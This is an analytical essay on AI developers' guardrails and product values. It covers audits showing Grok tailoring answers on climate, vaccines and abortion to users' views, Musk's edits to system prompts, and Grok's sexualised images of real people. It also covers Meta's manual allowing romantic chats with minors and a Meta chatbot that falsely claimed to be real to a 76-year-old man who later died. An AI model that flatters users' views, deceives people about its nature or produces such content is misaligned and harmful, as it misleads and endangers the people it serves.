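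The systems almost completely agreed on Nazism. One scripted user says that history judges the Nazis "way too harshly" and that they gave people back a sense of pride. All six systems still condemned Nazism, and Grok scored 10 out of 10 with both this user and a neutral one. Many answers were just "Yes" to the question of whether Nazism was evil, and the judges, who saw the answer without the question, had often scored them as neutral or worse. Timoneda therefore rescored 75 of Grok's answers, which seems right, and the result depends on that correction.

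xAI had called Grok's replies of July 2025 "undesired" in the statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The audit fits that description, because a company that wanted its chatbot to praise Hitler would hardly sell one that condemns Nazism to a sympathiser every time he asks. It doesn't show what the bot on X would do in a thread full of trolls.

On climate change, by contrast, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to everyone. On a scale where 10 means that climate change is mainly human-caused and serious, their scores differed by less than 0.2 points between the strongest sceptics and the users most convinced by the science. Gemma stated the scientific consensus but declined to answer sceptics about half the time. Grok scored 9.64 when given no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans are responsible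 but played down the danger, and roughly a quarter fully agreed with the sceptics.

Grok did worse on vaccines, a topic that Timoneda added later and scored with only one judge. Its answers averaged 6.98 for users who had revealed nothing and 3.71 for moderate sceptics, on a scale where 10 means that vaccines are safe and effective.

These answers lean towards xAI's politics, but they are hard to defend by xAI's own standard, because a chatbot built to seek the truth shouldn't describe the same physical evidence differently depending on who is asking. So a selective effect can fit a company's sympathies and still be something the company did not want, or at least has said it does not want. xAI may have aimed for a chatbot that doubts official sources and ended up with one that also gives way to people who doubt them.

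The end of the abortion conversations raises a similar question, when the user changes the subject and asks whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's side on abortion. When it took a position, it answered with a plain "Yes" in 35% of cases with strongly anti-abortion users and never with users who favoured abortion rights. In effect, it guessed the user's view on guns from their view on abortion and agreed with it. This finding is fragile because the two judges often disagreed about one-word answers on guns, and the effect is no longer statistically significant under Claude's scores alone.

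### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before he tested Grok 4.3. The table shows the share of each release's answers that took a position and the average score of those answers.

| User | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23%, score 9.24 | 29%, score 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29%, score 5.05 | 15%, score 5.05 |
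| Undecided | 0% | 7%, score 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13%, score 1.90 | 33%, score 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1%, score 0.00 | 16%, score 0.83 |

Grok 3 agreed with both sides when it answered at all. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strong liberals and answered conservatives much more often. Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans significantly more conservative, and the change for strong liberals is large. But moderate conservatives got less restrictive answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3, so xAI did not simply push every answer to the right. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an auditor who looked only at averages would have missed nearly all of these changes.

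The comparison was not part of the registered design, and some of the averages rest on very few answers. For example, Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Nobody can repeat the test, because Grok 3 is no longer available. Timoneda also says that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training for something else. A statement from xAI before the release that it wanted its model to stop agreeing with liberals about abortion would show that the change was intended, but he cites none.

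He also accessed Grok through xAI's interface for software developers (its API) rather than through X. His results may therefore miss deliberate instructions that apply only on X, where xAI has put many of its best-known ones.

### The New York Times test

Reporters at The New York Times had already studied those instructions in 2025. According to The Decoder, they used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. For each test they added one of the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This let them roughly recreate earlier versions of the bot and see how its answers changed with its instructions.

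Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say without "neutral statistics" with the 16 May prompt. With the 6 July prompt, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk had publicly complained about an answer describing right-wing violence as deadlier. In another case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

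Musk publicly objected to a specific answer from Grok and promised to change it, and Grok then gave an answer that matched his known concern about birth rates. That order of events makes an accident unlikely, and it is some of the best evidence that xAI intended to change Grok's politics. The new answer, "low fertility rates", is no more a matter of fact than the one it replaced, which is awkward for xAI because Musk had presented the change as correcting a mistake.

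By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as FlowingData (2025) reports. heise online also describes a shift to the left, while The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics. If the shift was real, the same instructions moved some answers the way Musk wanted and others the opposite way. xAI intended the instructions, but in that case it can't have intended all their effects. Not every social answer moved left. On 8 July Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July it said there were two.

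The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version came from deliberate editorial choices for an audience on X. This is a reasonable conclusion, since xAI was already selling a more neutral chatbot and chose where to add the instructions.

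The neutral business version can be reconciled with Timoneda's results, although he also used Grok without the prompt from X. The Times asked its questions without first revealing a user's politics. When Timoneda did the same, Grok refused 98% of the time on abortion and stayed close to the scientific consensus on climate change. Its lean on these topics appeared mainly after he revealed a user's views. The two tests also involved different models, about a year apart.

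### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They asked for essays, speeches, press releases and social media posts in Swedish rather than opinions, because many people use these tools to write. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 kinds of writing task and worded each combination neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, which made 24,717 requests for each model and 148,302 in all. They then had Gemini classify each text by whether it supported or opposed the proposal, on a scale from −2 to +2.

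Grok 4.3 differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. Its positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, while the other five had averages between 0.77 and 0.82. The largest difference was on a proposal to make health and school staff report undocumented migrants. When the request was neutral, Grok's texts averaged +1.22 and the others' averaged −0.03. Grok's texts were also more favourable to deporting foreigners for minor offences and to life sentences for teenagers.

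Some of this may be because Grok tends to write one-sided texts in favour of whatever proposal it gets. It did so most of the time on 50 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model. A model like that will look tough on crime if the proposals are tough on crime. The gender proposals are a good check because they point in opposite directions, so a habit of agreeing would have raised Grok's scores on both. Instead, Grok's texts were less favourable than the other models' to a third legal gender (−0.46 against +0.83) and more favourable to repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+1.92 against +0.79).

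The lean was also only a tendency. When prompted neutrally about a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 20 entirely against and 25 that were balanced. When users explicitly asked it to argue for or against a proposal, it did so more than 90% of the time.

Bruinsma and colleagues found no party that Grok clearly preferred. Its texts were about equally close to the positions of the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. No difference between parties remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, for Grok or for any other model. The human check of Gemini's classifications was unfinished. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against treating such patterns as direct evidence of an ideology, because safety rules, training data and later training can all produce them.

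The study found that Grok leaned to the right on these issues without the prompt from X and without knowing anything about the user, which the other two tests could not show. Its training is therefore the most likely source. xAI may have moved its political preferences from the prompt into the training between 2025 and 2026, which would make them harder to see and to reverse. But the studies differ too much in their questions, languages and scoring to establish this.

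### What former employees say

Measurements of Grok can show a pattern but not a motive, so former employees' accounts matter. Several spoke to The Verge in early 2026, and Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* summarises what they said. One called safety a "dead org at xAI". Another said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because to him safety "means censorship, in a sense". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one of them also said many people at xAI had become disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content.

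If the remark about censorship is accurate, xAI's weak safeguards were deliberate. But the speaker was anonymous, had recently left, and was describing what another man thought. He was better placed to know whether anyone worked on safety, but "zero" is probably an exaggeration, since the Washington Post's sources counted two or three people on xAI's safety team for most of 2025.

The available claims about motive come from people with very different interests, and none of them has been tested in court.

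| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model and saw safety as censorship | A former employee, to The Verge | Report of anonymous testimony |
| Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers about sexual images | People who spoke to The Washington Post | Report of insiders' accounts |
| xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product | Virginia's attorney general | Allegation in a lawsuit |
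| Some staff left because of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution" | Musk | Public statement |
| Safety is everyone's job | Musk | Public statement |

Musk replied that safety is everyone's job, and a small safety team indeed doesn't prove that a company neglects safety, since engineers can build safeguards into their own work and a separate department can be powerless. But this approach works only if ordinary engineers can object to a release and be heard. One of The Verge's sources described the opposite, saying, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If that is even roughly true, nobody could stop a bad decision under this approach.

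Commercial pressure is a strong alternative to Musk's beliefs as an explanation. The former employees who complained about safety also complained that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase", copying what OpenAI had done a year before, which does not suggest a company with its own vision of what a chatbot should be. Looser rules on sexual content may have been an easy way to stand out, and Tangermann calls the turn to adult content "arguably desperate". The Washington Post also connected the sexualised images with a drive for users. On this account, xAI knowingly accepted the risk of harmful images because it wanted growth.

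Thin staffing suggests that harmful output was less deliberate. Two or three people can't properly test a chatbot, an image generator and a set of flirtatious avatars, so they could have missed harmful output even if every manager wanted to prevent it. But managers decide how many people to hire, so they may have accepted the risk by hiring too few.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If Musk's beliefs drove the decisions, xAI should have kept its guardrails loose even where this cost it money. If growth was the motive, xAI should have loosened them where this attracted users and tightened them when the costs rose. If xAI was merely short of staff, it should have had failures of every kind, including some that embarrassed Musk.

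Grok's political instructions fit the explanation from belief fairly well. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line within a week of a scandal that had alarmed potential business customers, although the line may also have pleased its audience on X. The images fit the growth explanation better. xAI let the tool run while interest was growing fast, then limited it to paying users, and announced a ban on pictures of real people in revealing clothing only after governments had begun to act. Grok's remarks about white genocide under posts about baseball look like the result of too few people checking changes. Belief could also explain that understaffing, if xAI hired so few people for safety work because its leaders disliked it.

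## Whether the differences last under pressure

A developer that believes in its guardrails, whether loose or strict, should keep them when they start to cost it money. Erotic chat and flirtatious characters are a useful test case, because the big developers took openly different positions on them in 2025 and some have since changed theirs.

### Erotic chat at four companies

xAI released its companion characters in July 2025, less than a week after the Hitler posts. Paying subscribers could talk to animated figures such as Ani, a flirtatious anime woman. Musk announced them simply as a "cool feature", and in August he predicted that AI companions would raise the birth rate. Users had to switch the characters on, which spared people who hadn't asked for them. But xAI accepts users from the age of 13, and a paid subscription is a poor check on age. Under pressure from governments, xAI later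 restricted sexualised images of real people. It kept the permissive modes, which SpaceX was still describing to investors in 2026.

OpenAI announced a similar move on 14 October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without them. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports his slogan, "treat adult users like adults". This is the argument that needless refusals are failures too, and it predated the announcement. OpenAI had said in its first Model Spec, in May 2024, that it was exploring how to allow such content in age-appropriate settings. 404 Media was sceptical about the timing,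 pointing to reports that OpenAI was spending its cash quickly.

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that anonymous sources told the Financial Times the risk was too great for a feature that would contribute little to the business.

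None of these reasons implies that OpenAI had changed its mind about what adults should be free to do. The anonymous account describes OpenAI weighing a small benefit against a large expected downside, and the wish for more research suggests it was unsure how large that downside was. In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

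OpenAI has meanwhile worked on telling adults from children. In August 2026 it began to introduce a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and to enrol young users automatically, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). Such a system protects teenagers, but OpenAI would also need one before it could offer erotica to adults, so building it doesn't show whether the company will eventually do so. Mistakes have become riskier in any case. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

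Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, refused to follow. Nine days after Altman's post, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said of simulated erotica, "That's just not a service we're going to provide", and added that other companies would build it. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the capabilities of such bots "very dangerous". The refusal was consistent with his earlier view, since he had argued in an essay that August that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person.

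Anthropic's policy is stricter than Altman's plan for OpenAI, which based access on the user's age. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, even for verified adults, although the company allows only adults to use Claude.

Neither company has faced much pressure to abandon its refusal. Microsoft sells much of its AI to employers, who don't buy erotica. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude, although its own rules must have kept that share down. Both companies may hold these values firmly, but their consistency so far is weak evidence that they do. xAI has remained tolerant under much more pressure, including investigations and lawsuits.

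### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta is the best-documented case, because journalists and a court have made its staff's private writing public. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal manual called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Like xAI's manual for raters, it told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The manual was more than 200 pages long, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

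Whoever wrote the manual had thought about limits case by case. Under one rule, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another let a chatbot praise a child's looks but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The manual was stricter in some other areas. It required chatbots to reject requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and it suggested answering a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. It banned hate speech but made an exception that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

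The manual also said that the outputs it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Approval therefore meant that Meta would tolerate an answer, so the romantic conversations look more like a risk Meta accepted than a behaviour it chose.

Meta apparently wanted engagement in exchange, current and former employees told Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that he pushed for looser guardrails, including exempting romantic role play from the ban on explicit content.

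DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that came out in January 2026 in the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults have romantic chats with characters under 18, and wrote that such a product was not "advisable or defensible". According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and for a public case built on "choice and non-censorship". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted to be known for these products and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

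If the messages are accurate, Meta's own staff had explained the danger, so the company did not need a rival's scandal to learn about it. But the attorney general chose these documents to support his case, and Zuckerberg wrote none of them. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, pointed to those limits and accused the state of cherry-picking.

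Meta then retreated in stages.

| Date | Pressure at the time | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reported sexual chats involving underage characters | Called the newspaper's test "manufactured" but changed its chatbots |
| August 2025 | Reuters asked about the manual | Removed the passages on romance with children |
| Later in August 2025 | Members of Congress had criticised the rules | Announced interim limits on romantic and other sensitive talk with teenagers |
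| January 2026 | The New Mexico trial was weeks away | Removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version |
| October 2026 | Meta had lost the New Mexico case in March | Let parents see the topics their children raise with Meta AI, but not the conversations |

*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes weaker oversight than safety staff had wanted in 2024, which was a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. The link with the trial is also loose. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a verdict about harm to children on the company's social networks (Newsday, 2026), and Meta's chatbots were not the main issue.

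In a letter to Zuckerberg, US senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote that Meta had used the rules internally and revised them only when Reuters made them public. Meta actually removed the passages after Reuters asked about them but before the article appeared. Markey's main point still holds, because Meta has not described any internal review that found the problem earlier. He had also asked the company in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

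Meta's correction in August was late and narrow. Meta left its rules on romantic role play with adults unchanged, and the manual did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people. Horwitz reports that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had never fully recovered from a stroke. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Four months after his death, the chatbot was still inviting users on dates, including a Reuters reporter.

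### Can an approved rule be a mistake?

Stone said that the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. This excuse could be valid even though Meta had written down and approved the passages, because companies have rules at several levels, and the levels can conflict. A parliament can pass a law properly and still violate the constitution. Similarly, if Meta already had a general ban on sexualising children, a manual that allowed romantic conversations with them contradicted the ban, no matter how many people had signed it. A chatbot that obeyed the manual would then fail by Meta's own standard.

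This defence works only if the ban predates the scandal. Stone described it only after Reuters started asking questions. The message about Zuckerberg's views in February 2024 is some evidence of an earlier but narrower limit on explicit talk with at least the younger teenagers.

The defence also requires the approvals to have been careless. A lawyer who signs off 200 pages can easily miss a sentence, but a rule with sample dialogue and an age threshold is harder to miss. The defence is most believable for the manual's example of a compliment to an eight-year-old. Meta's chatbots are for people aged 13 and over, so, as Markey pointed out, the manual set rules for children whom the company says it excludes. The example has no obvious commercial purpose, and somebody may have added it to illustrate a boundary without considering what it permitted.

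The manual's rule on romance with teenagers is harder to call a slip. Messages from March 2024 describe staff working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use, so the rule apparently recorded what the people in charge of the product had decided.

Meta soon gave a second explanation. When it announced its interim limits for teenagers, it acknowledged that its earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). If the policy itself was inadequate, Meta had made the wrong decision and the chatbots were following its standard at the time, so correcting the manual to match the policy would not have been enough. Each explanation may fit different passages. The example of the eight-year-old may well be a failure by Meta's own standard, while the romantic conversations with teenagers look like a risk that Meta accepted and later regretted, or decided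 was no longer worth taking.

### Neutrality and the federal order on "woke AI"

Governments can also put pressure on a developer's politics through what they buy. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order used Gemini's images of popes and Vikings as an example of what to avoid, without naming Google. It also told officials to let vendors comply in part by disclosing information such as system prompts, specifications and test results.

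A developer can ignore the order if it gives up federal customers, because the order doesn't ban any chatbot. But it put more financial pressure on some product values than on others. A company that openly wanted its model to promote diversity now risked losing government sales, while xAI had been calling its product "truth-seeking" for two years.

Other developers had claimed to be neutral before the order. In its Model Spec of February 2025, OpenAI instructed its models not to pursue an agenda of their own. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April, it wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political topics, and it promised to remove the bias. In August, after the order, Meta hired Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to advise it on political bias, a step The Decoder connected with complaints about "woke AI". Developers' claims also became more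 specific. In October OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on a test it had designed. In November Anthropic published even-handedness scores from its own test: 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5.

The timing suggests that the companies were partly addressing a customer, though they were also continuing earlier work. They could do both without changing their values, because "neutral" is vague enough to describe very different products. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) argue in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* that language models have "no neutral default". One of their examples is a business email making a counteroffer. What counts as polite or suitably direct differs between Japan, Iran and Italy, so a model that ignores the reader's culture still chooses a style that suits some readers better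 than others. Political questions are also hard to answer neutrally. In Timoneda's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 still conceded more to liberal users than to conservative ones on abortion, months after OpenAI had published its improved figures. A developer can therefore adopt the government's vocabulary and keep most of its product as it was.

### What a reversal can show

A company can reverse a decision without concluding that it was a mistake, although people often take a reversal as an admission of one. That OpenAI shelved its adult mode and Meta removed its companions for teenagers doesn't prove that either company had learned its lesson. In the earlier decision model, the low-cost developer weighs its yearly benefit (B) against its estimated chance of an incident (p) and the cost of one (C). It would stop if B fell far enough, or if either p or C rose far enough.

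| What changes | B | p | C | Expected cost (p × C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5% | 20 | 1 | Continues |
| A new law triples the cost of an incident | 2 | 5% | 60 | 3 | Stops |
| The developer learns that incidents are more likely than it thought | 2 | 15% | 20 | 3 | Stops |
| The developer stops caring much about the setting | 0.5 | 5% | 20 | 1 | Stops |

Outsiders see the same announcement whether p rises, C rises or B falls. The developer has learned something about its product only if p rises. If C rises, it has learned about the law, and its view of the setting and its dangers may not have changed. Its values have changed only if B falls.

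Reported objections from investors are enough to explain why OpenAI cancelled its planned erotica feature. OpenAI may also have learned from Grok, whose sexualised images had set off investigations in several countries about two months earlier. If so, this would be a rare example of a developer learning from a rival before having a comparable scandal of its own. The lesson would have been indirect, because Grok's victims were mostly people in altered photographs, while OpenAI was planning erotica for consenting adults.

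The scope of a correction is better evidence that a company has learned than the fact that it made one. A developer that understands why something went wrong will usually fix similar problems before anyone complains about them. Meta removed the passages that Reuters had asked about but still let its chatbots claim to be real when talking to confused adults, which looks like a response to bad publicity. Its decision in January 2026 to remove all teenagers' access to companions went further than the original complaint. That is stronger evidence of learning, although a trial was about to start and may have influenced the decision.

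What a company does once the pressure eases also helps show whether its values have changed. xAI restored its "politically incorrect" instruction within a week of deleting it, so the deletion did not reflect a change of values. Meta has said that removing its companions for teenagers is temporary, and OpenAI has put its adult mode on hold without ruling it out. If either company brings its product back with much better safeguards, that would suggest it had learned about the danger but still wanted roughly the same product.

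A reversal also doesn't prove that the earlier value was fake. People will give up most of their values under enough pressure, so it is more useful to ask how much pressure it took. xAI made concessions much sooner on sexualised images than on politically incorrect answers, which suggests that the political aim matters more to the company. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the pressures were different. Governments can fine a company or block its product over sexual images of real people, while in the United States the First Amendment gives xAI a strong defence against any attempt to punish it for Grok's political tone.

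## When a recurrence counts as a failure

Whether a product failed depends on what its developer built it to do. A product can be unpopular, or even illegal somewhere, and still do exactly what was intended. A feature dropped under pressure has therefore not necessarily failed, though people tend to conclude that it has.

### Failure needs a requirement

Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines failure as the "loss of ability to perform as required". A kettle that stops heating at 80°C has failed if its maker sold it for boiling water, but not if its maker sold it for green tea. *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, includes a definition from a software standard under which a product fails if it can't perform "within previously specified limits". Without the word "previously", a manufacturer could change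 the limits after its product had failed to meet them.

The word "loss" suits pumps better than chatbots, because a chatbot can fail a requirement it was never able to meet. A pump wears out, but a program that gives a wrong answer today would usually have given it on the day of release. This may be why another entry in the dictionary, Electropedia's *failure* (2020), excludes software-only items from its definition. Grok may never have had the ability it seemed to lose in July 2025, since Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get past its safeguards fairly easily over seven months.

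Engineers also classify failures by cause, and Electropedia lists misuse as one cause. X answered the lawsuits over Grok's images by saying that users had deliberately broken its rules. In engineering terms, that is a claim about why the product failed, and it doesn't show that it worked.

Researchers who study organisations use a broader definition. According to The Field Guide's *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)*, a 2005 paper by Cannon and Edmondson counted any deviation from expected results as a failure, including avoidable errors and the bad outcomes of legitimate risks. Edmondson's *Why failing also matters* defines failure as an outcome that "deviates from desired results", rather than from expected ones.

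When an accepted risk leads to a bad outcome, whether that outcome counts as a failure depends on whether failure means a departure from what was "expected" or from what was "desired". A developer that accepts a 5% chance of a scandal each year can hardly be surprised when one happens. But it didn't want the scandal, so by Edmondson's later wording the scandal is a failure even if the risk was sensible. Behaviour that the developer chose is not a failure on either wording. The July 2025 posts were a failure on both, if xAI's account is true. In a statement quoted by Engadget, the company said that its update "undesirably altered" Grok's behaviour by "unexpectedly incorporating" old instructions.

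Cannon and Edmondson take five conditions for an "intelligent" failure from Sim Sitkin, another organisation scholar. These conditions help to judge a failed gamble that a developer might defend as a useful experiment. The action must be thoughtfully planned, its outcome must be uncertain, and its scale must be modest. People must also respond to the result quickly and know the field well enough to learn from it. Grok's image tool fails the condition on scale because it produced 4.4 million images in nine days. The July posts fail the condition on planning because, by xAI's account, nobody had planned the change.

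### Who sets the requirement

These definitions leave open who decides what a product has to do. Public authorities set many of the requirements for a bridge, whereas the developer sets most of them for a chatbot.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described how companies use such targets. A company's *aspiration level* is the lowest performance it will accept, which managers base on the company's own past results or on those of companies they regard as peers. Managers mostly leave things alone while results stay above that level. When results fall below it, they search for a solution until they find one that seems good enough.

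Suppose two developers each know that their chatbot produces three hateful replies per million. One accepts at most one per million, so it sees a problem and starts looking for a fix. The other accepts up to five, so it does nothing. In the earlier decision model, a developer weighed a setting's benefit against its expected cost. Here it only checks whether a result is good enough, which is probably closer to what a busy company does.

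The target also affects what a company learns from an event. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) explains that an organisation becomes more likely to repeat a routine that has met a target, and less likely to repeat one that has missed it. If xAI's main target in December 2025 was to attract users, the nine-day rush of requests for edited photographs was a success, and xAI would have learned to keep going. The rush was a serious failure if the main target was to keep users within xAI's rules.

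Companies usually have several targets, and managers can respond to a bad result on one by pointing to a good result on another. Organisation researchers expect this more often when the targets are ambiguous and the people in charge are powerful. Both conditions apply to xAI, whose best-known aim, "truth-seeking", is ambiguous and whose owner has great personal control.

### Can a company define its failures away?

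A serious objection to judging developers by their own standards is that a company can avoid failure by setting low ones. In the extreme case, xAI could announce that it wants whatever Grok happens to write, and then nothing Grok wrote would count as a failure.

A company can also lower its standards gradually, without anyone deciding to. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to this. The title refers to organisations getting used to breaking their own rules when nothing bad happens. From the Challenger space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they conclude that an organisation can follow its safety process completely and still cause a catastrophe. The three disasters show that this can happen, but not how often. Meta's chatbot manual is a less dramatic example,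 since the company's lawyers, policy staff and engineers had all approved the passages on romance with children.

The best reply to the objection is to judge a company against what it said before the event. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect in January 2025, almost a year before the flood of images. It prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. Grok later published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, which Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described as an apparent violation of the policy.

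xAI could answer that the policy restricts its users and not Grok. That is mostly true, but a company that forbids people to make something with its product has told us that it doesn't want the product to make it. xAI also wrote in the policy that it aimed to ensure that people used the service in a way that was "compliant with the law, responsible and safe for humanity". That is an aim for the company itself.

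A recurrence can still count as a failure when the developer had broadly warned users about it. In June 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) warned users that Grok's output could be "offensive" or "objectionable, inappropriate", and offered the service "as is". Grok's antisemitic posts appeared a month later. xAI had technically warned people that this could happen, but that doesn't mean it was trying to build a product that would produce such posts.

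A company can also rewrite its rules, so critics have to check which version applied at the time. By August 2026, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) explicitly prohibited "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's image to put them in an intimate or sexual context. The January 2025 wording was narrower. A picture of an adult stranger in a bikini may not be pornographic, so xAI could argue that many of the images broke no rule it had at the time. Critics can use the newer wording to judge later images, but not those from December 2025.

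This reply doesn't work well when the earlier aim was vague. Musk kept insisting that Grok was built to be "politically neutral", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, while his staff moved its answers to the right. It is hard to show that this contradicted his aim, because Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* points out that neutrality has no widely accepted definition and that many critics doubt true neutrality is possible. But even a vague aim like seeking the truth rules out some answers, such as a paragraph on farm attacks in reply to a question about a baseball player's pay.

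Judging developers by their stated aims gives them a reason to say less, since a slogan is harder to violate than a detailed document like OpenAI's Model Spec. If critics used no other standard, they would reward the companies that publish least. A law requiring developers to state their aims in some detail would reduce this problem.

The reply fails completely when a company plainly states a harmful aim. Suppose a developer advertises a tool that undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph, and the tool does this reliably. The developer has met its own standard and deceived no customer. We can object only by appealing to a common standard, such as the duty not to harm the person in the picture. Minnesota wrote its law to address tools like this one.

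A recurrence counts as a failure if it conflicts with the developer's existing aims or promises, or with a common standard. It isn't enough that a rival would have been ashamed of it. Calling it a failure to *learn* from the rival also requires an earlier incident of the same kind, and a developer whose own aims gave it a reason to take notice.

### Six cases and four standards

The table applies these tests to the main cases and includes rivals' aims for comparison. "Fails" means the behaviour clearly broke the standard, "No" means no breach is known, and "Doubtful" means the standard is too vague or the evidence too thin. A promise has to be specific enough for a user to rely on, so "truth-seeking" counts as an aim but not as a promise.

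| Case | Company's prior aims | Promises to users | Common standards | Rivals' aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's rightward shift, 2025 | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Fails |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Fails | No | Doubtful | Fails |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
| Grok's images of real people, 2025–26 | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
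| Meta's rules on romantic chats with children | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| Gemini's historical images, 2024 | Doubtful | No | No | Fails |
| **Clear failures** | **3** | **0** | **2** | **6** |
| **Doubtful** | **3** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

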